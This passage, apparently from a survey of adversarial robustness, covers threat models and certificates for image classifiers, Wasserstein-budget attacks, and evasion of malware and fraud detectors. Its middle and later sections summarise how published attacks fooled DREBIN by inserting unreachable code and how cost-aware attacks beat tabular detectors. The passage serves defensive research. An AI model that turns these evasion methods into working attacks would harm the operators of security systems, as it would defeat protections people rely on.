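Muthukumar and colleagues then attacked six ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. The attacker had to keep both the ℓ∞ norm and the projected displacement of each perturbation within 16/255 (about 0.06), so the attacks didn't test projected displacement alone.

| Network | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ limit only | Robust accuracy, both limits |
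|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

The refinements changed these figures by at most one percentage point. Any extra limit on the attacker can raise robust accuracy, so the rise does not by itself show that the new limit excludes unsafe perturbations, which is how Muthukumar and colleagues interpret it. Changing each color value by at most 16 steps rarely turns one object into another, so most of the excluded attacks probably exposed real mistakes by the networks. The ℓ∞ budget also rules out the heavy noise and blur that the new threat model was meant to include.

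The attack may also have missed mistakes within both limits. It ran AutoAttack with the ℓ∞ limit alone, then moved each result into the set that projected displacement allows. The faster of Muthukumar and colleagues' two methods for this step shrinks the whole perturbation. In the segment example, suppose an attack finds the perturbation (−0.2, −0.02) and the permitted level is 0.05. Dividing the perturbation by four gives (−0.05, −0.005), which no longer fools the classifier, although reducing only the leftward movement gives (−0.05, −0.02), which still does. An attack that searches within both limits from the start could find more such cases, so the accuracies in the last column are upper bounds.

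### Perceptual threat models

Another approach is to measure how different two images look to people. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define the perceptual threat model as all changes that a person can't notice. Since nobody can compute this set exactly, they approximate it with LPIPS, a distance between the internal activations of an image network. They run both images through the network and scale the activations at each position in each layer to length 1. They then correct for layer size and combine the activations into one vector φ(x) for each image. The LPIPS distance is ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

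In a study with online workers, LPIPS distance agreed well with how noticeable people found seven types of attack. Laidlaw and colleagues also built attacks that search for a misclassified image within a given LPIPS distance of the original. The strongest attack reduced the most robust classifier in their tests to 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet.

Training on perceptual attacks also helped against other kinds. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the classifier withstood all five of these attacks: ℓ2, ℓ∞, small spatial distortions, recoloring and JPEG-based changes. A network trained on perceptual attacks scored 32.5%, although its training included none of the five. Networks trained on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks scored 12.3% and 0.5%, respectively.

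A perceptual threat model covers only changes that people wouldn't notice, so it excludes heavy noise on an image of a lionfish, which is easy to see but leaves the fish recognizable. Projected displacement, by contrast, isn't meant to rank safe changes by how visible they are, so Muthukumar and colleagues don't offer it as a measure of visual similarity.

A learned distance is the output of a neural network, and attackers can fool that network too. *LipSim* (2023) shows this for DreamSim and other recent perceptual distances. An attack can make the measured distance between two nearly identical images large. A threat model that uses this distance would then exclude a change that nobody would notice, and a certificate based on that threat model wouldn't cover the change.

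LipSim trains a 1-Lipschitz network to imitate DreamSim's internal representation of images, so that a tiny change to the pixels always causes only a small change in the representation. If distance in the learned space is the Euclidean distance between two such representations, a certificate of radius r in that space also covers every pixel change of ℓ2 size at most r.

Certificates for a perceptual distance already exist. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) stores labeled points, called prototypes, in the space of LPIPS vectors, and gives each image the label of the nearest one. If p is the nearest prototype and q belongs to another class, φ(x) must cross the plane halfway between them before q becomes closer. The distance to that plane is

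(‖φ(x) − q‖² − ‖φ(x) − p‖²) / (2‖p − q‖).

The smallest such distance over all prototypes q of other classes is a certified LPIPS radius. For example, if p is at 0, q is at 4 and the image is at 1, the radius is (9 − 1)/8 = 1. The proof holds even if LPIPS doesn't match human vision, but an attacker who can make a faint change with a large LPIPS distance can leave the certified region without anyone noticing.

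### What a certificate would have to cover

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a certificate for projected displacement. Muthukumar and colleagues use attacks in their tests, and their theorem is about the true labeling, which no one has a program to compute.

A certificate is easy to derive in simple cases. At the input (1, 0) in the segment example, level ε allows every point whose first coordinate is at least 1 − ε, whatever its second coordinate. If ε is below 1, a classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ gives the same answer at all these points, so it has a certificate for every such level.

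A certificate of this kind would also include an ordinary ℓ2 certificate, which holds even if the attacker ignores the restriction. Its radius would be εβ times the distance to the nearest representative of another class. A perturbation can't move an input farther in any direction than its own length, so every perturbation within this radius has a threat of at most ε. Certificates for transport paths or latent lines give no such radius.

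This also makes certificates for photographs hard to obtain. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 has 150,528 color values. If the nearest representative differs from it by a typical 0.2 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance between them is about 78. A certificate at level 1 would then guarantee an ℓ2 radius of about 39, far above the radius of 1 at which Cohen and colleagues certified some ImageNet images. Even the level of 16/255 from the attack tests would require a radius of about 2.4.

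The threat model also allows changes outside the ball. A picture's 49,950 unsafe directions can't span all 150,528 dimensions, so at least 100,578 dimensions remain in which every change has a threat of zero. A certificate at level zero would have to cover all of these changes, however large, as long as the color values stay in range. The definition doesn't ensure that they are all harmless, because some may alter small details that distinguish two classes but that none of the representatives capture.

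A nearest-neighbor classifier can meet the requirement for the images it has stored. With β = ½, an altered input below level 1 is closer to the original x than to any representative of another class. If the classifier stores x and all the representatives, the nearest stored image is therefore x or another image of the same class, so the label is correct. This proof fails for a photograph the classifier hasn't stored.

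Randomized smoothing with stronger noise in some directions than in others is a more practical approximation. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) develops three ways to choose such noise. Dividing each coordinate by the standard deviation of its noise reduces the problem to ordinary smoothing, so the proof of Cohen and colleagues still applies, and the certified region becomes an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

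Suppose the noise added to the 50.4-millimeter bolt has a standard deviation of 0.1 millimeters in length and 50 in brightness, and the base classifier compares the length with 50 millimeters. The classifier errs only if the noise shortens the bolt by more than 0.4 millimeters, or four standard deviations. If we knew the probability of error exactly, the certified ellipse would extend 0.4 millimeters in length and 200 in brightness, which avoids both faults of the ball. But the ellipse limits lengthening as much as shortening, although lengthening a long bolt never changes its label.

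## What does a certificate for a whole distribution guarantee?

A certificate for one photograph limits what an attacker can do to that photograph. Someone who runs a classifier on a million photographs may care more about the total number of mistakes. In that case, one can limit the attacker's total effort across all the photographs and prove a bound on the classifier's average performance.

### An average budget

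Let P₀ be the distribution of clean inputs and P the distribution after the attack. The threat model is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every P whose Wasserstein distance from P₀ is at most a budget ρ. The attacker may move any input anywhere, as long as the average distance moved is at most ρ. An altered input keeps the true label of the input it came from.

Suppose a classifier labels every clean input correctly with a certified radius of 1, and the attacker can move inputs by at most 0.1 on average. The attacker must move an input by at least 1 to get it mislabeled, so getting a share s of the inputs mislabeled requires an average move of at least s. At most 10% of the inputs can therefore be mislabeled, but the guarantee doesn't identify which ones. If the limit of 0.1 applied to each input instead of the average, no prediction would change.

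The attacker benefits when the radii are unequal. Suppose half the inputs flip at a distance of 0.1 and half at a distance of 2. The average distance is 1.05, slightly more than before. But flipping the entire first half uses only 0.05 of the attacker's average distance budget, and the remaining 0.05 is enough to flip another 2.5% of the inputs, so the attacker can make 52.5% of the predictions wrong. A high average radius is therefore a poor measure of robustness under this threat model, because the attacker can target the inputs with the smallest radii first.

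A Wasserstein ball doesn't keep inputs on the data manifold. In the earlier example, the data lie on a segment and the classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 99x₂. On average, a data point is about 0.0101 from the nearest input with the other label, in a direction almost perpendicular to the segment. An attacker with an average budget of 0.0102 can therefore make every prediction wrong, so no valid certificate can guarantee accuracy above zero at that budget.

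### Putting a price on each move

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi bound the worst average loss in the ball by charging the attacker for each move. The loss ℓ(z) measures how badly the classifier does on an input z, and c(z, z₀) is the cost of moving the clean input z₀ to z. For a price γ ≥ 0 per unit of cost, let

φ(z₀) = the largest value of ℓ(z) − γ · c(z, z₀) over all inputs z.

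This is the highest loss the attacker can cause from z₀ after paying for the move. By definition, every possible move satisfies

ℓ(z) ≤ φ(z₀) + γ · c(z, z₀).

Now take any allowed attack and average both sides over all pairs of clean and altered inputs. The average cost is at most ρ, so

worst average loss ≤ γρ + average of φ(z₀).

The term γρ is the penalty for using the entire budget, which the attacker may divide among any inputs. We can compute the other term from the clean inputs alone, one input at a time. The inequality holds for every γ, so we can choose the γ that gives the lowest bound.

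In the earlier example, let the loss be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, let the cost be distance, and suppose every input must move a distance of 1 to be misclassified. The attacker gets 1 − γ by causing a mistake and 0 by leaving the input alone, so φ is the larger of the two. With ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.55 at γ = 0.5, 0.1 at γ = 1 and 0.2 at γ = 2. The bound is lowest at γ = 1, where it matches the earlier 10%. Sinha and colleagues cite a duality theorem showing that the bound is exact at the best γ if the loss and the cost are continuous.

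Their own loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. A bound on it also limits the number of mistakes. When the network predicts a wrong label, it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of at most 0.07 therefore means at most about 10% of predictions are wrong.

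### Why the attacker has to be weak

Computing φ is hard because it requires finding the best possible move from each input. A search that stops at a suboptimal move gives too low a value, so the result is no longer a proven bound. For networks with ReLU units, finding the best move is NP-hard.

Sinha and colleagues avoid this by penalizing moves heavily. Suppose the penalty for moving an input from z₀ to z is γ‖z − z₀‖², and the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit the input moves. Subtracting the penalty from the loss adds a downward curvature of 2γ in every direction. If 2γ is greater than L, this outweighs any upward curvature of the loss, so the function to maximize has a single peak and ordinary gradient ascent finds it. ReLU networks have no finite L, because their gradient jumps where a unit switches on, so Sinha and colleagues use exponential linear units, which are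 smooth.

The same condition keeps the moves short. At the peak, the loss rises exactly as fast as the penalty, so

‖∇ℓ(z)‖ = 2γ‖z − z₀‖.

When 2γ > L, the attacker moves the input by less than ‖∇ℓ(z)‖/L. If the gradient has length 5 and L is 1,000, that distance is less than 0.005. With the same γ, the bound is still valid for a larger budget ρ, but it grows by γ for each unit of ρ and soon becomes useless.

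Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, explain why this rules out strong attackers for deep networks. Even the Lipschitz constant of a network's output is NP-hard to compute, and the usual upper bounds are around a million for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Bounds on how fast the gradient changes are generally no better. If the penalty for altering inputs is large enough to guarantee a single peak, the inputs barely move, so the bound covers little more than ordinary performance.

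Sinha and colleagues ran into this limit even on MNIST. At their main setting, the function had a single peak for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty on perturbations to allow a stronger attacker, the condition failed for over 10% of the images. Gradient ascent may miss a more damaging perturbation of those images. They call their method a heuristic at large budgets.

Extending the bound from a sample to the population adds an error term that shrinks like 1/√n with the number of inputs n but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this term may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit it from their plots of the certificate. A fixed test set needs no such term, because the argument behind the bound applies to any distribution, including that of the test images. The test-set bound also covers an attacker with a limit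 on each input, since if the transport cost for each input is at most ρ, the average is too.

### Accuracy under noise

Randomized smoothing gives a bound on accuracy itself, without any condition on the network. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, add random noise to each input once and return the network's answer, with no vote over many noisy copies. Let h(x) be the probability that this answer is correct. If two inputs are close together, their noisy copies have nearly the same distribution, so h can't differ much between them. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and inputs a distance d apart, the difference is at most

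ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1.

The attack pairs each clean input with an altered one at distance d, and accuracy falls by at most the average of ψ(d) over these pairs. Because ψ rises ever more slowly with distance, its average is at most its value at the average distance. An attacker with an average budget of ρ can therefore reduce accuracy by at most ψ(ρ).

With σ = 0.5, the bound is 8.0 percentage points at a budget of 0.1, 38.3 points at 0.5 and 68.3 points at 1. A model that is 80% accurate on noisy inputs therefore keeps at least 72.0%, 41.7% and 11.7% accuracy, respectively. The bound is the same for an attacker who may move every input by up to ρ, so letting the attacker divide the budget unevenly across inputs doesn't weaken the guarantee.

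The ordinary smoothing certificates of Cohen and colleagues give a similar result but require much more computation. Suppose the noisy answer is correct with probability 0.99 for every input. Their formula then gives a certified radius of 1.16, so by the earlier argument an attacker with an average budget of 0.1 can make at most 8.6% of the majority votes wrong. Under the bound of Kumar and colleagues, the accuracy of single noisy answers remains at least 91.0%, down from 99% without an attack. Majority voting needs many noisy copies of each input, while the method of Kumar and colleagues needs only one and estimates the accuracy for the whole distribution at once. That estimate took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence.

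Distance can also measure something other than the difference between pixel values. Kumar and colleagues also certify a CIFAR-10 network against changes in color, hue, brightness and saturation. A color shift is defined by three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. It multiplies each color's values by 2 to the power of that color's number, then rescales the image so that its highest value is 1. For example, the shift (1, −1, 0) doubles the red and halves the green before rescaling, and its size is the length of the vector, √2. The noise consists of random color shifts.

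Applying two color shifts in a row is the same as applying one shift by their sum, so the proof covers the classifier as it is actually used, receiving only the altered image. Training doesn't ensure that Wong and Kolter's learned perturbations combine this way.

Some kinds of noise remove the effect of the attack. If the noise rotates the hue by a uniformly random angle, the attacker's earlier rotation has no effect, and accuracy is the same at every budget. For color shifts, Kumar and colleagues achieve this by randomly keeping one of the three color channels. After rescaling, a single channel is the same whatever factor the attacker multiplied it by. Certified accuracy is then 87.1% at every budget.

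The noisy classifier's certified accuracy against pixel changes is far above the accuracy of an undefended network under attack. The attacker looks for a small change to each image that fools the undefended network and keeps the change only if it is smaller than a threshold, which saves the attack budget for vulnerable images.

The theorem also applies in reverse, from altered photographs to clean ones. Some people alter the photographs they publish so that a model trained on them will fail on clean photographs. If the alterations are small on average, the noisy classifier's accuracy on clean photographs can't be much lower than its accuracy on altered ones. So if such a classifier does well on the altered photographs, the alterations haven't made them useless for training. In the experiments, however, the noise also reduced overall accuracy considerably.

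### Attacks that spend the budget unevenly

Without added noise, one can still bound the loss with a Lipschitz constant. Let the cost be distance, and suppose the loss rises by at most L per unit. If we set the price at L, no move gains more than it costs, so φ(z₀) is just the loss at z₀ and

worst average loss ≤ average clean loss + Lρ.

In *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) look for a smaller L than the usual product of the layers' sensitivities. A ReLU network is linear on each region where the same units are switched on. They calculate the network's sensitivity on every such region, and for ℓ2 distance they take √2 times the largest value as L.

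They also prove a lower bound on the worst average loss, with a slope l in place of L. The attack behind it moves a few inputs extremely far. Suppose a region extends forever in some direction, and the loss rises by l per unit of distance in that direction. The attacker moves a share ρ/t of the inputs by a distance t, which uses exactly the average budget ρ. The loss on each of these inputs rises by about lt, so the average loss rises by about lρ. The attacker must also move the inputs into the region, but this extra distance hardly matters when t is large. In some cases l equals L, and the certificate is exact. But color values have a limited range, so an attacker can't move a photograph this far.

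Le and colleagues state a similar lower bound for smooth networks, taking l to be the steepest slope anywhere. That bound can't hold for every budget ρ, because lρ grows without limit as ρ increases, while some smooth networks have a bounded loss. For example, a network with one layer of tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, has bounded scores and therefore a bounded loss. The upper bound doesn't have this problem.

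A tighter bound may still be too loose to use. With L = 10 and a budget of ρ = 0.5, the term Lρ alone is 5, which is more than the loss of 2.3 from always assigning equal probability to ten classes. The number of ReLU regions can also be very large. Le and colleagues illustrate the match between the bounds on a network with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units. For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, their bound grows like n^(H/2), where n is the input size and H is the number of layers. At n = 100 and H = 12, this factor is a trillion.

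Their experiments on large networks use two attacks. The simpler one leaves half of each input's probability in place and moves the other half up to twice as far as a per-input limit would allow. The stronger one estimates how far each image must move before its label changes, then uses the budget on the images that need the smallest changes. The table compares the stronger attack with AutoAttack, which may use the full budget on every image but can't transfer budget between images.

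| Data set and network | Budget | Unaltered images | Limit on each image | Limit on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 32.90% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 55.57% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.85% | 39.18% | 6.71% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 17.96% |

For the network in the first row, the average-budget attack causes mistakes on another 60.8% of the images. Since the average change over all images is at most 8/255, the average change over these images is at most about 13/255. Many images that withstand a change of 8/255 must therefore fail under changes that are not much larger. The attacker can make these larger changes because easier images need less than 8/255.

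Le and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks significantly overestimate robustness, but the figures show only that 73.71% is too high if read as robustness to an average budget. A benchmark that limits each change to 8/255 correctly reports how its attacks do within that limit, and the new attack exceeds the limit on some images. The accuracies in the last column also come from attacks, so the true values could be even lower.

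### The shape of the best attack

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues study an attacker who maximizes the average loss minus λ times the average squared distance between clean and altered inputs. They prove that the attacker's best transport map T, which sends each clean input to its altered version, is cyclically monotone, meaning that no reassignment of the altered inputs to the clean ones would reduce the total squared distance.

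Reassigning the altered inputs among the original inputs leaves the altered distribution unchanged, so the average loss stays the same. If the reassignment also shortened the moves, the attacker could do the same damage with smaller changes, and the original map would not have been the best. When labels are fixed, this argument applies only to reassignments within a class, because an altered image that the classifier gets wrong when the original is a cat may be classified correctly when the original is a dog.

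The paper is named after Brenier's theorem, a similar result about ordinary optimal transport for squared distance. Under mild conditions, the best map in that problem is cyclically monotone and is the gradient of a convex function. The best map in the attack problem also has this structure, even though the altered distribution is not fixed in advance.

Standard attacks treat each input separately and follow the gradient of the loss uphill. If the loss has several peaks, an input may climb the wrong one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example with two inputs, at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The first ends at (2.17, 1.98) and the second at (−3.96, −2.00), for a total squared distance of about 36.6. Exchanging the two destinations reduces the total to about 28.0 without changing the altered points, so about 8.6 units of the attack's transport were unnecessary.

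The Monge gap measures how much farther an attack moves points, on average, than it needs to in order to produce the same distribution. An attack provably falls short of the best one by at least this gap times λ, the penalty on moving points. In one dimension, following the gradient in small enough steps never creates a gap. In higher dimensions it can, unless λ is large enough to guarantee that the attacker's penalized objective has a single peak, which is the condition of Sinha and colleagues.

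The paper proposes two stronger attacks for training. One repeatedly assigns each clean input the best altered point found for any input in the same batch, then continues increasing the attack objective from there. The other trains a neural network that is convex in its input and uses the network's gradient as the attack map, which makes the map cyclically monotone by construction.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the convex method had 57.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 54.47% for the batch method and 48.86% for training with separate gradient attacks. The convex and batch methods also had higher accuracy on unaltered images and the smallest Monge gaps of all the methods tested. But a smaller gap didn't always mean higher accuracy under attack. One earlier method had a gap seven times as large as the separate attacks and still did slightly better, at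 50.37%. The six CIFAR-10 networks that Le and colleagues tested at the same budget all did better, at 66.1% to 85.0% under AutoAttack, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they were not trying to build a state-of-the-art training method.

None of this certifies a classifier, because a better attack only raises the lower bound on the worst average loss, and a certificate needs an upper bound. Cyclical monotonicity doesn't show that an attack is the best one either, since an attack that leaves every input unchanged also satisfies it. The paper does prove that the batch method comes arbitrarily close to the best attack, with a probability that approaches 1 as the batch grows. But the proof assumes that clean inputs have positive density everywhere, which is false if they lie on a lower-dimensional manifold.

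At one point, the paper says that the close agreement between AutoAttack and a simpler attack "certifies" that the gain is genuine. The agreement is evidence that the simpler attack wasn't failing for lack of useful gradients, but it doesn't certify the gain, because both figures come from attacks.

### Certificates that may be wrong for some inputs

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a different kind of average. The attacker may change every input by up to a fixed radius r, and the certificate may fail on a small share of inputs. Allowing these failures greatly reduces the computation. Ordinary smoothing evaluates the network about 2,000 times per image, while the proxy certificate adds noise once, evaluates the network once and certifies the prediction if its score exceeds a threshold.

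The method sets the threshold using a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabeled images. It runs the computationally demanding certificate once on each image. An image that passes can't be a false approval, because the certificate proves that its prediction is constant. The method then picks the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the images that didn't pass.

"Few enough" depends on the radius, because an attacker can also push up the proxy's score. To keep false approvals below α under attack, the method limits them on the clean calibration images to

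Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

For α = 5% and σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.41% at r = 0.5 and 0.083% at r = 0.75. The calculation counts one extra false approval as a safety margin. With 500 images, the lowest possible rate is therefore 1/501, or 0.20%, so no threshold can meet the requirement at r = 0.75. A calibration set of about 1,200 images would be large enough. Another version estimates the effect of noise on each calibration image from thousands of samples, which also makes larger radii possible.

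At r = 0.14 on ImageNet, the proxy correctly certified 48.5% of the images, compared with 56.1% for smoothing. At r = 0.5, the figures were 28.0% and 47.6%. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so each image takes 51 evaluations in total instead of 2,000. On news articles in four topics, the proxy correctly certified 66.3% against one inserted token (a word or part of a word), compared with 84.7% for the certificate that takes more compute. At five insertions, the figures fell to 4.5% and 14.5%.

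The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the clean inputs, the choice of calibration set and the random noise, not for each input. If an attacker changes every input in the worst way within the radius, the expected share of inputs whose prediction changes and that are still approved is at most α. For a particular calibration set, the rate can exceed α. In one test without perturbation, it was 5.79% instead of 5%.

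This share is of all inputs, not just the approved ones. At r = 0.5, the proxy approves 29% of the images, so a share of 5% would mean that about one approval in six is false. The measured share was 0.26%, or about one approval in a hundred.

The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can choose the clean input. Suppose that for 40 out of every 1,000 photographs, a small change flips the prediction and the proxy still approves it. The false approval rate is 4%, within the 5% limit. An attacker who has to alter photographs as they arrive succeeds 4% of the time, but one who can submit any photograph can pick one of the 40 and succeed every time. The threat model assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the network, so they can find such a photograph just by testing some in advance.

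Zargarbashi and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker does not control which clean inputs arrive. The error rate can also exceed α in some regions and in rare classes. If a class makes up 1% of inputs, the proxy could be wrong about every input in that class and add only one percentage point to the overall error rate. Certificates for a Wasserstein ball have the same weakness. In the example with an average budget of 0.1, an attacker who submits only inputs from the vulnerable 10% could make every prediction wrong.

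Resubmitting an input also helps the attacker, as it does against a randomized purifier. The proxy draws new noise for each query, and the guarantee covers only one draw.

The method can also run the compute-heavy certificate on every input the proxy rejects. On ImageNet at r = 0.14, this combination approved 72.4% of images, slightly more than the 70.1% approved by smoothing alone, using an average of 829 evaluations. The extra step doesn't prevent false approvals, because it never checks the images that the proxy approves. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using proxy certificates to audit large data sets, monitor robustness and screen content in bulk, where a small share of errors may be tolerable.

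## Do real attackers stay close to the data?

A certificate for natural inputs protects a system only if the system has no attackers or something keeps them from submitting other inputs. That limit could be physics, a required format, a person or filter that rejects odd inputs, or the effort or expense of an attack. Most of these limits only require an input to be valid, meaning the system accepts it and it still serves the attacker's purpose. Valid inputs usually far outnumber natural ones. For example, any list of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255 is a valid CIFAR-10 image. The number of such images has about 7,400 digits, and almost all of the images look like static.

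An attacker who can only change objects in front of a camera is more limited, because they can't choose each pixel value. But they can put stickers on a road sign or wear glasses with a printed pattern, and the resulting photographs may look unlike anything in the training data.

### What the attacker wants

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue that a threat model for security should start from an attacker's goal and actual constraints, ideally those of a real attack on a real system. They distinguish five sets of inputs an attacker might be free to choose from.

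| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Any input that looks real to a person | A disguise that has to fool a face recognition system while guards watch |
| Any input that carries a certain content or function | Spam, malware |
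| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

None of these limits keeps an attacker on the data manifold. Even an undetectable change can leave the manifold if it is faint noise in an unnatural direction. The third limit comes closest, but it rules out only changes that people can see, and not all of those. Viewers of the boxing match don't mind if the pirate crops the picture or films a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight.

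Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether an attacker would bother to fool the classifier in the way researchers assume. Papers on adversarial examples often mention subtly altered stop signs that self-driving cars misread. An attacker could more easily and reliably knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

An attack on what was then the best defended network for MNIST shows how little a norm-ball defense may help. The network had learned to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, but its accuracy fell to zero when the attack changed only background pixels, which left the digits legible. A second attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no information about the network and took a median of six attempts to cause a mistake. Such images are far outside the norm ball and don't resemble the MNIST data, so neither kind of certificate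 would cover them.

### Norm balls as a minimal test

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, agree that norm balls are "highly limited" and don't match real threats well, but defend them as a precise problem on which researchers can measure progress. They argue that a classifier that fails in the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, although one that is robust in the ball may still fail against them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) similarly calls the norm ball a good way to formalize the problem for basic research but "not the real game".

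The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both main papers. Gilmer and colleagues explain that researchers began studying norm balls as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to other problems. In practice, the best defenses optimized robustness in the ball directly, and this robustness didn't seem to carry over.

The argument for a minimal test is sound when a realistic attacker can make every change in the ball. Someone who uploads image files can set each pixel, so a failure in the ball is a real weakness. A test restricted to natural inputs could miss it, as in the earlier example with data on a segment. But the argument can fail for classifiers that work on features extracted from an object, because the ball may contain combinations of features that no working object has.

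### Malware has to keep working

A malware detector may look at features such as the permissions a program requests or the web addresses it contains. An attacker can calculate which features would fool the detector, but still needs a working program with those features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four requirements for such an attack:

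- The attacker has a way to make the changes automatically.
- The program keeps its malicious function.
- It looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- Routine processing, such as the removal of code that never runs, doesn't undo the changes.

Meeting these requirements usually changes other features as well. For example, a function copied from another app may need further code and permissions to work. Pierazzi and colleagues call these changes side-effect features. They can make the program look more or less suspicious, and the attacker often can't calculate them in advance.

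The paper proves that a program can fool the detector only if some allowed change to the features fools it. A proof that covers all allowed changes to the features therefore also covers all real programs the attacker could write. The paper also proves that if some allowed change fools the detector, and the attacker can turn every allowed change into a working program, then a program that fools the detector exists.

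Such a proof is simple for DREBIN, an Android malware detector that adds up the weights of an app's features and reports malware if the total is positive. Suppose an attacker can add features but not remove them. The worst attack adds every missing feature with a negative weight. If an app's score is 2 and those weights add up to −1.8, the score can't fall below 0.2, so the detector still reports malware. This certificate covers every app the attacker can build by adding code, whether or not it resembles other apps.

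Experiments by Pierazzi and colleagues suggest that hardly any malware would have such a certificate under DREBIN. They collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. Their attack copies working pieces of code from harmless apps into malware, behind conditions that are always false but hard for automatic analysis to recognize as false. The inserted code never runs, so the malware behaves as before. The attack chooses the pieces that lower the detector's score most, skipping any that would add more than one new permission or a permission that Android classifies as dangerous.

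Before the attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of the test set's malicious apps. Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that attackers have to change more features, detected 4,108. The attack fooled both detectors with all of these apps except those on which the code-insertion software crashed. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes.

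Pierazzi and colleagues then compared statistics of the altered apps with those of harmless ones. On each statistic, the vast majority of altered apps fell within the range that covers 99.7% of harmless apps. By these measures the attacker stays fairly close to the data, but an app can have an ordinary value on every statistic and still combine those values in an unusual way. The apps that fooled Sec-SVM had statistics similar to those of the apps that fooled DREBIN, although they needed more added features. The number of changed features is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort, and it had made Sec-SVM look more robust than it was.

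A monotonic classifier has a certificate against added code by design, because its score can't fall when an app gains features. If it detects a malicious app, it also detects every version with more features. Pierazzi and colleagues report that on Windows malware, such classifiers had many false alarms and detected 13% less on average. The certificate also doesn't stop an attacker who adds a small piece of malicious code to a harmless app. The modified app scores at least as high as the harmless one, but its score may still be too low to raise an alarm.

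### Fraud has a price

Tabular data, such as bank records, combine features with different meanings. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of a fraud detector that sees the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. The criminal cares about how much it costs to switch from an Android phone to an iPhone and how much money the payment brings in. It makes little sense to ask whether the switch is perceptible.

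Kireev and colleagues therefore replace the norm with a cost, which can depend on which feature is changed and whether it is raised or lowered. One kind of attacker has a fixed budget for each record. Another attacks only if the gain minus the cost is at least some profit τ, so it can spend up to the gain minus τ on each record. This attacker can spend more on altering a $2,000 payment than a $200 one.

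They tested both kinds of attacker on Twitter accounts, card payments and home-loan applications. The attack repeatedly makes the change that shifts the classifier's score most per dollar. Averaged over three types of classifier, it succeeded on 87.0% of the Twitter accounts with unlimited money and 80.2% with a budget of $1,000 per account. When the attack could cost no more than the account was worth, it succeeded on only 21.6%. For card payments, the same restriction only reduced the success rate from 68.2% to 56.2%. Against one neural network that checked card payments, almost every attack succeeded, with an average profit of $125.

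These costs don't keep the attacker close to the data. Kireev and colleagues let numerical features take any positive value and categorical features take any possible value, independently of one another. The altered record is valid, but its combination of values may never occur among real customers. They count any attack that the attacker can carry out, can afford and gets the desired result from, even if the record's true class changes.

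A cost limit can nevertheless support a certificate. Suppose a bot detector flags every account with a positive score. Each dollar spent on fake likes lowers the score by 0.02, and each dollar spent on fake retweets lowers it by 0.01. An account with a score of 1.5 stays flagged unless the attacker spends at least $75. If the account is worth only $50 to its owner, evading the detector this way would lose money. The proof holds no matter how odd the altered account looks. The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because the proof remains valid if the true prices are higher than assumed.

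Ignoring every feature the attacker can change gives a stronger guarantee. Kireev and colleagues do this by setting those features to zero, so the attacker can't affect the prediction however much they spend. The table shows how much this lowers accuracy on unaltered records.

| Data | All features | Only features the attacker can't change | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
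| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

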